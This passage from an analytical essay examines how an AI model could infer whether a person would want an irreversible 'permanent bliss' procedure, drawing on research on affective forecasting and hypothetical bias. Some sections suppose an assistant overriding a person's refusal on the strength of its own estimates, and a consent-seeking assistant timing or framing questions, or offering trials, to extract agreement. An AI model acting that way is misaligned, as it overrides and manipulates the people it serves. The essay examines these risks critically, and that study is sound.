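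Such an assistant has no reason to ask Ruth if it puts *q* at 0.7. It would accept bliss for her after either answer, so the question can't change its decision and the value of the information is zero. If it asked and then ignored her reply, it would be following its estimates correctly, though a designer who saw this might suspect a fault.

Owen's refusal would carry even less weight. The threshold for him is about 0.985, so the assistant would override him unless it put the chance that he was wrong below about 1 in 65. This is disturbing because other people can use his severe depression as an excuse to discount what he says, and his suffering also tips the calculation towards overriding him.

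The thresholds also depend on probabilities that nobody can learn from past choices. If the three hypotheses about Ruth had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which fit her record just as well, the threshold for overriding her refusal would be about 0.57 instead of 0.73. With one third on each, the assistant would decline bliss by default, and would override her *acceptance* if it put *q* below about 0.64. An answer of the same quality could therefore settle the decision or have no effect on it, depending on the assistant's initial probabilities.

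### Requiring consent

A designer could forbid the assistant from arranging anything irreversible for Ruth unless she has agreed, whatever its estimates imply. The estimates might still matter after she agrees, for example if the assistant thinks she has misunderstood the offer.

*SIGMA* (2026) reproduces a specification, a written description of how an AI model should behave, with such rules. The model should not do anything that its "principal hierarchy", the people whose instructions it follows, has prohibited or would prohibit if asked. It should act on its best guess about their current wishes, "rather than conclusions they haven't yet reached", and check with them when it is uncertain. This would stop Ruth's assistant from reasoning that she would accept bliss if she thought about it long enough. Where the consequences may be irreversible, the model should also accept a worse expected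 outcome in exchange for less variance. Under this rule, the assistant would leave Ruth at a guaranteed 6 instead of taking a gamble with an expected value of 7.5.

The specification acknowledges that under this rule the model will act wrongly in a small number of edge cases, and justifies this partly by noting that people can usually return to a missed opportunity. That is reasonable for Ruth, who has a good life in the meantime, but less so for Owen, who is in pain while he waits. With *q* at 0.9, a rule that always follows his answer loses him 0.57 points a year on average, or about 23 points over forty years. If he became unable to answer, a strict rule would leave him at 1 indefinitely, an average loss of 6.5 points a year.

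These losses rest on the same guessed probabilities as the case for overriding him, so they shouldn't count for much more than that case does. There is also a practical argument for the rule, because people in bliss will probably not complain, and an assistant that could override refusals would be unlikely to learn which ones it had been wrong to override. It could repeat the same mistake with one person after another while receiving only favourable reports.

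Under a consent rule, an assistant that maximises the average has a reason to seek Ruth's agreement as well as her opinion, because it gains 1.5 points if she agrees to bliss and nothing if she refuses. It could ask when she has just come home sad from her mother's, or mention the pleasure first and the irreversibility last. To prevent this, designers would have to limit how and when it may ask, or have someone else ask. The rule also doesn't protect Ruth from an answer she gives freely but wrongly.

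### Choosing the question

The assistant could also look for better questions than "Do you want this procedure?" In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) developed a method for a system to choose its questions. It builds on the work of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who treated a designer's reward function as evidence of what she wants. In their example, Alice writes a reward function for an assistant that buys flights. She penalises high prices and stops but forgets about overnight flights, because her assistant never wrongly picked one during training. The system then asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, so the system learns that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight, which her original function didn't show.

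To find useful questions, the system maximises the information it expects from the answer:

$$\text{information} = \mathcal{H}[w \mid \text{question}] - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\big[\mathcal{H}[w \mid \text{question}, r^*]\big]$$

Here *w* is Alice's answer, *r*\* is her true reward function, and $\mathcal{H}$ measures uncertainty. The first term is high when the system can't predict the answer. The second is high when even someone who knew exactly what Alice wants couldn't predict it, because she tends to make mistakes on such questions. The best questions are therefore ones that Alice can answer reliably but whose answers the system can't yet predict.

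By this measure, a direct question about permanent bliss may not be a good one. If Ruth's answer is right with probability 0.9, it provides about 0.51 bits of information about whether she would be better off accepting, but at 0.6 it provides only about 0.03. Even an informative answer may not affect the decision. At 0.7 her answer provides about 0.11 bits, but the assistant would accept bliss whatever she said.

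Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on choices among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a 10 × 10 grid with hot objects to approach and cold ones to avoid. The system asked 20 questions in each experiment, and the questions it selected led to better choices in new environments than random ones did. But a computer simulated all the answers, and the system knew exactly how error-prone the simulated person was. Ruth's assistant doesn't have this knowledge, and its decision depends more on *q* than on any other number. Real people might also find it hard to answer when two options differ in many ways. Mindermann and colleagues expected this, so they designed simpler questions in which Alice adjusts the weights of one or a few features and can see how the system's behaviour changes.

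The method would probably have the assistant ask Ruth about lazy and busy weeks, and she could answer those questions well. But her answers still wouldn't cover the case where engagement drops to zero. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't infer a feature's weight when that feature is absent from the training environment.

Some systems ask only when their uncertainty passes a threshold. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an agent that has to cross a frozen lake and avoid the holes. The agent runs its neural network 100 times, with different parts switched off at random, and measures its uncertainty by how undecided the runs are and how much they disagree. If the uncertainty is above the threshold, the agent asks a language model for the next move.

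Asking did not consistently help the agent on new maps of the size it had trained on. When an agent trained on 8 × 8 maps moved to 4 × 4 maps, it scored 0 alone and 0.95 out of 1 with help from either of the two largest language models. But the agent asked at every step in these tests, so the threshold did not separate the moves that needed help from those that didn't. Asking was almost useless with four of the five smaller language models, three of which scored 0 on the 4 × 4 maps and one 0.07.

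A threshold has a further weakness in Ruth's case, because it works only if the assistant notices that it is uncertain. If the assistant had classified the procedure as a wellness treatment, it might not ask. A rule that requires the assistant to ask before any irreversible action, however confident it is, would still apply. The assistant would still have to recognise that the procedure is irreversible, but this is easier here than in most cases because the terms of the offer state that it cannot be reversed.

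### Trying it first

A reversible trial might make Ruth's answer more reliable. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between information available without developing a site and information available only by developing it. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants while the land stays as it is, but an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. The case for some development is stronger when only development can supply the information. How much is sensible depends on how quickly the information accumulates. Freeman had assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything.

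A week of bliss could help show whether Ruth would stay engaged with the world, which the terms of the offer leave open, though it would not reveal everything about a lifetime of bliss. If she did stay engaged, even a worst-case planner could agree to the procedure. Someone else could supply much of this information by trying bliss for a week while Ruth watched, so that she could learn it without risking a change in her own preferences.

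The trial's effect on her answer is harder to judge. Ordinary life might seem dull when she returned to it. Pearce's revised essay attributes the frantic lever-pressing of stimulated rats more to wanting than to liking, and if a week of bliss had a similar effect on Ruth, she might crave more whether or not it was good for her. If the trial changed what she cares about, the assistant would also have to decide whether to trust her judgement from before it or after it.

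Such a bias would make one of her answers more informative than the other. Suppose that after the trial Ruth is certain to say yes if she would be better off accepting, but also has a 50 per cent chance of saying yes if she would be worse off. A yes would then raise the probability that only pleasure counts from 60 to just 75 per cent, while a no would rule that hypothesis out. Before the trial she might instead be biased towards refusing, because people often refuse things just because they are strange. If she were certain to refuse when she should, but also had a 50 per cent chance of refusing when she should accept, a yes would establish that only pleasure counts, while a no would lower the probability only from 60 to 43 per cent. On these assumptions, the most convincing answers would be a yes from someone who has never felt bliss and a no from someone who has.

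An assistant that needs Ruth's consent could also exploit the bias. If a week of bliss makes almost everyone say yes, offering her that week is an effective way to get her consent to bliss for the rest of her life, and an assistant that maximises the average would choose whichever trial had the strongest effect. Ruth should therefore decide about the trial as carefully as about the procedure. She could settle beforehand how long the trial will last, who will question her afterwards, and how many months of ordinary life must pass before her answer counts.

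## How well people predict the feel of a radically new experience

Without a trial, Ruth can only judge the procedure by imagining it. Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings affective forecasting, and they have often compared such predictions with what people later report. *Affective forecasting*, a report by the well-being research organisation Happier Lives Institute, says people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad. They are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. They usually overestimate both, an error called the impact bias.

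### Break-ups, tenure and an election

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reports some of the founding studies. In the first, 532 students at the University of Texas rated their happiness from 1 to 7. Those who had never been through a break-up averaged 5.27 and expected to be at 3.89 two months after one. Those who had been through one in the past two months averaged 5.42, about the same as those who never had.

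The second study concerned tenure, the decision that gives an American academic a permanent post. Thirty-three assistant professors predicted an average of 5.90 for the first five years after getting tenure and 3.42 for the same period after being refused it. Among people who had had the decision within the past five years, those who got tenure reported an average of 5.24 and those who were refused it reported 4.71. The refused group had only seven people, so its average is unreliable. The assistant professors' predictions for years six to ten were about right.

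Both studies compare some people's predictions with other people's experiences, and someone who would take a break-up very badly may work harder to avoid one. Gilbert and colleagues therefore questioned the same voters before and after the 1994 election for governor of Texas, though they reached only 25 of the original 57 the second time. Supporters of the losing candidate had expected to rate their happiness at 4.07 a month after a defeat, but they rated it at 5.33. They had also come to think better of the winner, George W. Bush, who had not yet taken office.

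The bias in these three studies was much stronger for bad events (an average correlation of about 0.4) than for good ones (at most 0.12). Students without a partner, for example, predicted quite accurately how happy they would be in a relationship. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people have a "psychological immune system", a set of excuses and reinterpretations that helps them get over bad news, and that they don't anticipate its effect. They concede that there are other possible explanations, such as that people may see losses as bigger than gains.

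If the same pattern held for bliss, Ruth wouldn't overrate its pleasure by much. But she may also see the offer as a loss, because she might stop seeing her mother and her friends, and people in these studies misjudged losses most. If she refused and was content a year later, that would be weak evidence that she had been right to refuse, since the Texan voters came to accept Bush within a month.

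### Where the errors come from

One cause of the impact bias is focalism, which means focusing on the change and forgetting the rest of life. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who imagine their team winning an important game but leave out the deadlines at work and the car that needs fixing. In a 2000 experiment by Wilson and others, fans who first wrote down what they would be doing in the days after a game overestimated its effect less, though they still overestimated it.

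People also neglect adaptation. In *The Utility of Different Health States as Perceived by the General Public*, Sackett and Torrance (1978) report that members of the public rated life on kidney dialysis at 0.39, where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is full health. Dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. The patients might only have been using the scale differently, so Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, measured mood directly. For a week, 49 patients and 49 healthy people recorded how they felt when prompted at intervals by a handheld computer. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy, but healthy people predicted they would be much less happy on dialysis.

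However, adaptation is often incomplete. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, Lucas (2007) used surveys that followed people in Germany and Britain for years. The life satisfaction of those who became disabled fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little afterwards. So healthy people can misjudge a disability and still be right that it makes life worse.

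A third error is to project one's present state onto the future. Read and van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack that they would receive a week later, at a time of day when they would probably be hungry. Of those who were hungry when they chose, 78 per cent picked something unhealthy, compared with 56 per cent of those who had recently eaten. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, describe such predictions as a blend:

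$$\tilde u(c, s' \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,u(c, s') + \alpha\,u(c, s)$$

Here *c* is what the person will have, *s* is her current state and *s′* is her state when she has it. The function *u* gives how much she enjoys *c* in each state, and α measures the bias. At α = 0 she predicts correctly, and at α = 1 she assumes she will feel about *c* exactly as she does today.

Suppose a month without her mother or friends would score 2 for pleasure if Ruth lived it as she is now, and 10 if she lived it in bliss. With α at 0.6, she predicts 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2. That is below the 6 of her present life, so she would refuse bliss even if she cared only about pleasure.

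### The dispute over the questions

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that the usual way of measuring the impact bias exaggerates it. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general". Later, they ask people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people take the first question to be about their feelings towards the event, so the two answers would be about different things.

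They tested this with 394 students around the 2008 presidential election. Three weeks beforehand, supporters of John McCain predicted a happiness of about 3 out of 9 if Barack Obama won, whether the question was about their happiness in general or about the result. After Obama won, the researchers asked some of them how happy they were in general, and they were 1.44 standard deviations happier than they had predicted. The researchers asked others how happy they were about Obama's election, and they were about as unhappy as they had predicted.

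Across supporters of both candidates, predictions correlated 0.89 with later feelings about the result and only 0.30 with general happiness. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because anyone could have guessed that Obama's supporters would be pleased and McCain's would not. But Levine and colleagues also asked another group of students how they had understood the question about general happiness, and 75 to 81 per cent, depending on the wording of the options, said they had taken it to be about the election.

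They then combined 84 earlier studies, which had nearly 10,000 participants in total. People overestimated their feelings by 0.80 standard deviations when researchers asked about general happiness after a delay, by 0.37 when the delayed question mentioned the event, and by about zero when researchers asked about the event straight after it happened.

In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert objected that the analysis omitted studies that contradicted it, miscoded others and pooled conditions meant to have opposite effects. They calculated that the bias for immediate questions about the event was 0.50 rather than zero, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies.

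Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, rejected most of the recoding and ran another experiment. One group read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad the whole article would make them feel, averaging 4.92 out of 9. People who read the article averaged 4.33 when they rated their feelings straight afterwards, and 2.93 when they watched a neutral video for two minutes before rating them. The gap between 4.92 and 4.33 was in the usual direction but was not statistically significant. Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their happiness overall, but they still dispute how well people predict their feelings about an event while it is on their minds.

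More recently, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary days in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*. They had 209 people in Australia predict each evening how they would feel the next day, then asked them up to nine times that day how they felt. On average, participants overestimated their positive feelings by only 2 to 3 points out of 100. They were worse at predicting how their own days would differ. A day they predicted would be 10 points better than usual turned out only about 2.6 points better. They also tended to overestimate how excited and enthusiastic they would be, but not how relaxed or peaceful.

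These people had lived through thousands of days much like the ones they were predicting, but Ruth has no such experience of bliss. Novelty may matter less than one would think. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli, 2022) combined earlier studies and found that people predict their happiness after life-changing experiences no worse than after others. But those studies could only cover experiences that somebody has had, and nobody has had permanent bliss.

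The dispute about wording bears on how hard permanent bliss is to predict. How Ruth feels about a new car differs from how she feels in general because she soon stops thinking about the car. In bliss the pleasure is always there, so her feelings in general are the feelings that the procedure produces. If Levine and colleagues are right that people are fairly good at predicting feelings that hold their attention, permanence makes bliss easier for her to predict in this one respect.

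### Lottery winners

The best-known evidence that the happiness from great good fortune wears off is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978). They interviewed 22 people who had won between $50,000 and $1 million in the Illinois lottery, 22 people who lived near winners, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the neighbours at 3.82, which was not a statistically significant difference. The winners also took less pleasure than the neighbours in everyday things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend.

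The accident victims' happiness was 2.96, well below the neighbours', so the study doesn't show that winners and accident victims end up equally happy, though people often cite it for that claim. It also doesn't show that winning had no effect, because a study with 22 people in each group would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation more than half the time.

*Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw, and compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. The large winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference showed no sign of shrinking over time. Each $100,000 raised satisfaction by about 0.037 standard deviations. At that rate, even a million dollars would add less than 0.4 standard deviations,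 which a study as small as Brickman's would usually miss.

So the older conclusion, that people return to their starting point whatever happens to them, was too strong. But the Swedish winners' happiness rose less than their satisfaction with life, which is partly a judgement about how one's life is going. Money seems to have a lasting effect on that judgement and a smaller one on how people feel. Permanent bliss would guarantee the feeling but not necessarily a favourable judgement. A lottery study can't show what lasting intense pleasure would be like, because no prize has ever produced it.

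### Asking someone who has been there

People can avoid many errors of imagination by asking someone who has already had the experience. *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009) tested this with five-minute speed dates. Some of the women saw the man's photograph and profile before predicting how much they would enjoy meeting him. Others saw only how much one other woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group's errors were about half as large.

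Most of the women still believed that the photograph and profile would have been the better guide. A second experiment, on how people react to a peer's judgment of them, had similar results. The participants in both experiments were students at one university, so the person reporting was probably quite similar to the person predicting. A report from someone very different might help much less.

Ruth can't use the best available method, because nobody can report on permanent bliss. Even the first person to have the procedure could report only on the time so far.

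The speed-dating result is also a reason not to rely on a more detailed description. If Ruth's assistant collected everything scientists know about the procedure and presented it beautifully, the result would be like a very good profile of the man, and Ruth would probably trust it too much.

### What the terms settle

Some of these errors are about facts the offer stipulates, such as whether Ruth will get used to the pleasure or whether worries about the car will crowd it out. If she says she would be miserable without her friends, her assistant can point out that the terms rule out misery.

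Telling Ruth that the bliss is unfading may not change how she imagines it, though. In laboratory experiments, Gilbert and colleagues gave people bad news that was either easy or hard to explain away. People who only predicted their reactions expected to feel equally bad in both cases, although news that is easy to explain away is much easier to get over. Similarly, if people already imagine ordinary pleasures as lasting, they may picture an unfading pleasure much as they picture one that fades. The assistant could check by also asking Ruth about a bliss that wears off after a month. If she gave the same answer for the same reasons, it should doubt that she had taken in the permanence.

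Ruth also can't learn from the terms what "intense pleasure" would feel like. One cause of error that Gilbert and colleagues list is misconstrual, in which people imagine one version of an event and get another. Their example is "going blind", which could mean losing one's sight slowly from a condition present at birth or losing it suddenly while rescuing a child from a fire. "Intense pleasure" is at least as broad. Ruth might think of the first weeks of being in love or of lying in a warm bath with nothing to do, and she might want one for life but not the other.

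How intense the pleasure is also matters to the decision. The earlier example gave bliss 10 points for pleasure only because that was the top of the scale. If bliss scored *P* instead, and still nothing for engagement, it would beat her present life, which is worth 6, whenever

$$w_p > \frac{6}{P}$$

where *w_p* is again the weight she puts on pleasure. That weight has to exceed 60 per cent at *P* = 10, but only 30 per cent at *P* = 20 and 6 per cent at *P* = 100. Someone who cared mostly about engagement might then be better off accepting, provided that the weighted sum still described her at such extremes, which nobody knows. "Well above what a good day brings" is compatible with all three numbers. Ruth can't tell them apart by imagining harder, since she has only her own good days to build on.

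### Predicted happiness and choice

Even if Ruth predicted the pleasure exactly, her assistant couldn't infer her choice from the prediction. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones (2012) gave about 2,700 people pairs of options and asked which option they thought would make them happier and which they thought they would choose. The respondents included patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, adults across the United States interviewed by telephone, and students at Cornell University. In one pair, one job paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and the other paid $140,000 and left time for six.

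The two answers agreed in more than four cases out of five, so predicted happiness is a good guide to what people say they would choose. But the disagreements were systematic. Some people said they would take the better-paid job even though they expected to be happier in the other. Benjamin and colleagues also asked how each option would affect other parts of life. Expected effects on people's sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped explain their choices even after the researchers controlled for predicted happiness.

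The researchers tried several measures of well-being, and the gap between happiness and choice varied with the measure but did not disappear. This partly answers the objection that respondents understood "happier" too narrowly, and that a fuller measure would have included purpose and family. A fuller measure also wouldn't help the assistant much, because the offer guarantees pleasure, and the assistant would again face the question of whether Ruth would have any purpose in bliss.

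The high rate of agreement probably doesn't carry over to permanent bliss either. In most everyday choices, the option people expect to make them happier is also fairly good for their family and their sense of purpose, or at least does them little harm. The procedure might offer far more happiness than any job while removing all purpose and control. Ruth could believe every term of the offer and expect to be happier than she has ever been, but still refuse because nobody else visits her mother on Sundays.

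## The gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose

Benjamin and colleagues asked people which option they thought they would choose, but nobody had to take the job or lose the sleep. Any survey about permanent bliss has the same weakness. Ruth could tell a researcher that she would have the procedure and then decline it, or say she would refuse and later have it. Economists call the difference between what people say they would choose and what they actually choose "hypothetical bias". They have studied it for decades because, for many goods, what people say is the only evidence they have.

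### Asking what a forest is worth

Clean rivers and unspoilt forests have no market price, so a government that wants to know how much the public values one usually has to ask. This method is usually called *contingent valuation*. A respondent reads a description of the good and of how she would pay for it, perhaps through a tax, and then names the most she would pay or says yes or no to a given price. *Behavioral anomalies in contingent values and actual choices* traces the idea to proposals by Bowen in 1943 and Ciriacy-Wantrup in 1947. Davis first applied it in 1963, using questionnaires to value recreational hunting in the Maine woods. Bowen had worried that what people said might differ from what they would do.

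To measure the gap, researchers need a good they can sell. They ask one group what it would pay, have a second group pay real money for the same good, and divide the first average by the second. If the averages are $13.50 and $10, the ratio is 1.35. Studies that test the same people both ways tend to find a smaller gap, possibly because participants want to look consistent.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues describe some early experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. Bishop and Heberlein found that stated values for hunting permits were consistently higher than real ones. In 1987 another team sold pints of strawberries and found that people paid about what others had said they would. Harrison and Rutström later looked at the strawberry data more closely and argued that the results were mixed, with stated values 58 per cent too high on average.

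### How large the bias is

List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experimental studies. Murphy and colleagues then applied stricter rules, keeping only comparisons in which both groups answered by the same method, gave amounts of money, and were buying something rather than giving it up. That left 28 studies with 83 comparisons.

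The average ratio was 2.60, which agrees with the common belief that people overstate their values by a factor of two or three. But the median was only 1.35. Ten comparisons had ratios that averaged 10.3 and reached 25, while the other 73 showed a modest bias, with an average of 1.54. Murphy and colleagues found no pattern in the extreme cases and thought it would be premature to dismiss them as outliers.

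Later analyses drew on more data. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* uses 462 observations from 87 studies. In *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, Penn and Hu (2018) went through more than 500 articles and used 131 studies to explore where the bias comes from and how to reduce it.

Murphy and colleagues found that the best predictor of the bias was the stated amount itself. Their simplest model is

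$$\ln(\text{paid}) = 0.199 + 0.498\,\ln(\text{stated}) + 0.046\,[\ln(\text{stated})]^2$$

This predicts a real payment of $10.24 for the average stated value in the data, $26.55, and $3.89 for the median, $7.18. The ratio of stated value to predicted payment is therefore about 2.6 at the average and 1.8 at the median.

Other influences were less clear. Bias was lower when people chose between options than when they had to name a price, and higher among students in laboratories, though Murphy and colleagues couldn't tell whether the students or the laboratories were responsible. List and Gallet had found less bias for private goods than for public ones, but Murphy and colleagues found this in only some of their models. They attributed the inconsistency partly to the lack of a theory of why hypothetical bias occurs.

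None of the variables in these models measures familiarity with the good, though one would expect it to matter a great deal, since someone who buys strawberries every June knows what she pays for them. If Harrison and Rutström are right about the strawberries, some bias remains even when the good is very familiar.

### Warnings, certainty ratings and consequences

The simplest remedy is a warning, which economists call "cheap talk". Before the question, respondents read that people tend to overstate what they would pay, and that they should answer as if they were about to spend their own money. A second remedy is to ask people afterwards how certain they are, and to count an unsure yes as a no. A third is to tell respondents, truthfully, that their answers may affect what happens.

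Nine of the studies that Murphy and colleagues collected reported results both with and without some correction. In all nine, the corrected ratio was lower on average. Across the nine studies, the median fell from 2.66 to 1.18 and the mean from 5.42 to 1.59. The improvement is large, but it combines the effects of warnings, reminders about people's budgets and statistical adjustments. In the regressions, the effect of correction was significant in one version of the full model and disappeared in another.

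Penn and Hu found that warnings, certainty questions and consequentiality all helped reduce the bias. Therapy Toronto's *Study suggests people overestimate what they’re willing to pay when answering surveys*, a news item about their work, reports that consequentiality reduced it by 95 per cent. It describes consequentiality loosely, as emphasising to participants that their honest answers are important and valuable. The figure comes from pooling many studies, and those that used consequentiality may have differed from the rest in other ways, so a researcher who adds a sentence about consequences to a survey shouldn't count on removing nearly all of the bias.

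Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether warnings work. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, report that warnings work better when the bias is large, and suggest that some studies may have found no effect because there was little bias to remove. Warnings also work better for public goods and in combination with other remedies.

### Products of an entirely new kind

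Companies face a version of Ruth's problem whenever they plan a product that nobody has used. They can ask people whether they intend to buy it, but some specialists distrust the answers. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* quotes Nagle and Müller's pricing textbook on direct questioning about prices, which "should never be accepted as a valid methodology". In *When do purchase intentions predict sales?* (2007), Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta concluded that intentions do predict sales, but better for existing products than for new ones.

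The gap exists partly because people don't yet know what they like. *Preference discovery* (2025) reports an online experiment with fictitious goods. The researchers assigned each good a value for each participant, who at first could only guess it. Participants learned most, but not all, of their preferences by choosing repeatedly. They sometimes reversed their choices, mainly in the early rounds, and they tried new goods less often over time, so some goods could remain untried.

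This complicates the usual comparison between what people say and what they do. Studies of hypothetical bias generally treat what people pay as their true preference, and count what they say they would pay as wrong where it differs. That is reasonable for strawberries, since a buyer who regrets a pint loses a few dollars and knows better next time. In the experiment, though, participants' first choices were real, and participants were still fairly likely to reverse them later. Ruth could not reverse a choice of permanent bliss. If she accepted, her acceptance would be a revealed preference in the economists' sense, but it could still be a mistake.

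In *Premarket Forecasting of Really-New Products* (1996), Urban, Weinberg and Hauser described "information acceleration", a way of preparing people to judge an unfamiliar product. They applied it to an electric car when hardly anyone had driven one. Before saying whether they would buy it, participants used a multimedia simulation of the world in which the car would be on sale. They could look round a showroom, read articles and hear what other drivers thought. This was meant to bring their answers closer to those they would give a few years later, after learning the same things in the ordinary way.

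A designer could build something similar for Ruth that showed her the clinic, the consent form, newspaper coverage from a year when 5 per cent of adults had had the procedure, and a visit to a neighbour who was one of them. This might well help with one source of error, since she would no longer be refusing just because the idea was strange to her.

A driver's opinion of an electric car can be based on a prototype, but a scriptwriter would have to invent the neighbour's behaviour in bliss. If the neighbour is warm and still grows tomatoes, Ruth sees a life with 10 points for pleasure and perhaps 6 for engagement. If he smiles at the wall, she sees 10 for pleasure and 0 for engagement. The terms of the offer allow both, so the scriptwriter would be deciding the fact on which her answer probably depends. It may be best to show her both versions. If she accepts in one case and refuses in the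 other, her assistant has learned that she cares about engagement, and also that no simulation can settle the matter until someone knows which version is realistic.

### Why there is no correction factor for bliss

Suppose 40 per cent of people in a careful survey said they would accept permanent bliss. Someone who holds the common belief that people overstate their values by a factor of two might halve that figure and forecast that 20 per cent would actually accept it.

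That would misuse the ratios, which compare amounts of money. Murphy and colleagues left out 13 studies that reported only the share of people who said yes, because a ratio of shares means something different. The bliss offer doesn't cost money either. Ruth would give up her engagement with the world, so the closest comparison is with studies that ask what people would have to receive to give something up. There is very little evidence of that kind. List and Gallet had eight such observations and concluded that the bias was larger there, but Murphy and colleagues showed that the result depended on two extreme values from one study, which also used different methods for the stated and the real amounts.

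One could instead ask people what they would pay for bliss and put the answer into the formula, but the data used to fit it run only from 8 cents to $301. If Ruth said a million dollars, the formula would predict a real payment of about $7.7 million, because above roughly $36,000 the squared term makes the predicted payment larger than the stated one. Nobody should believe this prediction, because it applies the formula far outside the range of its data. A value learner makes the same mistake if it scores bliss with weights learned from holidays.

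To get a proper correction factor, researchers would need to make a group of people a real offer of permanent bliss and count who accepted. They wouldn't have to wait to find out whether the bliss was good. A few hundred offers might be enough to estimate what share of people who say yes in surveys would go through with it. The estimate wouldn't help those few hundred people, and it would help Ruth less than it seems, because a model can predict the number of takers correctly without identifying who they are, as the BART forecast showed. People who received later offers would also know others in bliss and have heard what became of them, unlike the first group.

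Bookings would be a less drastic source of evidence. Suppose people could reserve an appointment, pay a deposit and cancel up to the last minute. The deposit would make a reservation better evidence than a survey answer. If half of those who booked never turned up, that would show a gap between their earlier commitment and their final choice, but not which was wiser, because people can become too afraid to do things that are good for them.

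### Which way the answers would be wrong

With most goods, researchers at least know the likely direction of the error. In Harrison and Rutström's review, stated values were too high in 34 of 39 observations. Understatement is uncommon and mild, with the lowest ratio of stated to actual value in Murphy and colleagues' data being 0.76.

Surveys could plausibly overstate or understate how many people would choose bliss. A survey answer doesn't commit anyone to anything, so people may say yes too often because they don't yet feel what they would lose. If Ruth accepted, she would have a last Sunday with her mother, and she may not feel the force of that until the day before. But people may also say no too often. Supporting a nature reserve in a survey makes a good impression, while someone who says she would leave her family for endless pleasure may worry about how it sounds. People who condemn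 the procedure over dinner might also feel differently late at night with the consent form in front of them, when refusing would mean giving up something that might be marvellous, especially if they were as unhappy as Owen.

No experiment has compared the strength of these forces, and researchers can't apply the usual corrections without knowing which way the bias runs. One correction uses ratings of how certain people are of their answers. For ordinary goods, economists count unsure acceptances as refusals. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30 out of 100 people accept bliss in a survey and 70 refuse, but only 10 of the acceptances and 40 of the refusals are confident. The economists' method puts acceptance at 10 per cent. If the bias runs towards refusal, the unsure refusals should count as acceptances instead, which gives 60 per cent. A gap of that size would not be surprising for a question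 on which few people feel sure.

A warning is no easier to write. It would have to tell Ruth either that people accept bliss too readily in surveys or that they refuse it too readily, and there is no evidence for either claim. Either warning would bias her answer. A neutral version, asking her to answer as if the procedure were tomorrow morning, would avoid this and probably do some good.

Consequentiality carries over best, because if Ruth's assistant follows a consent rule and tells her that it will act on her answer, the question is no longer hypothetical and there is no hypothetical bias in the strict sense. The bias remains in everything the assistant might have relied on before that conversation, including old surveys, remarks she made after films, and a language model's prediction of what she would say. An assistant that uses these to estimate her real choice has to correct them by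 an unknown amount in an unknown direction. If it still needs that estimate because Ruth can no longer answer for herself, the estimate should have very wide error bars.

### The books with the fake notes

Part of the question can be studied with real stakes. In *Red or Blue Pill?*, Arrieta and Bolte (2023) registered an experiment on whether something a person never finds out about can make his life better. Economists can't investigate this by giving him the choice, because he would then know what he had chosen, so Arrieta and Bolte had other people choose for him.

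In their design, a participant decides for another participant, called Alex in the instructions. Alex will receive two books by well-known economists, containing either original handwritten notes from the authors, addressed to him, or fake ones. He prefers the originals, but once he had the books, neither he nor anyone else could tell whether the notes were real. He will also get a surprise bonus, and the participant can give up some of it to make sure he gets the real notes. Twelve choices measure how much the participant will give up. The first is between real notes plus $1 and fake notes, and the last is between real notes and fake notes plus $50.

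Participants complete the list twice, once assuming Alex learns which notes he has and once assuming he never does. Someone who thinks only Alex's beliefs matter should give up money only in the first case, while someone who thinks his beliefs are irrelevant should give up the same amount in both. A participant who gives up $10 when Alex will know and $4 when he won't seems to care about both what Alex believes and which notes he actually has. Arrieta and Bolte planned for 1,500 participants, and for 1,000 of them they varied what Alex expected to receive.

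Arrieta Zefferino, in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, reports that 42 per cent of participants treated welfare as independent of beliefs, 22 per cent treated it as entirely dependent on them, and 29 per cent cared about both beliefs and reality. So about 71 per cent put some value on a fact that Alex would never notice.

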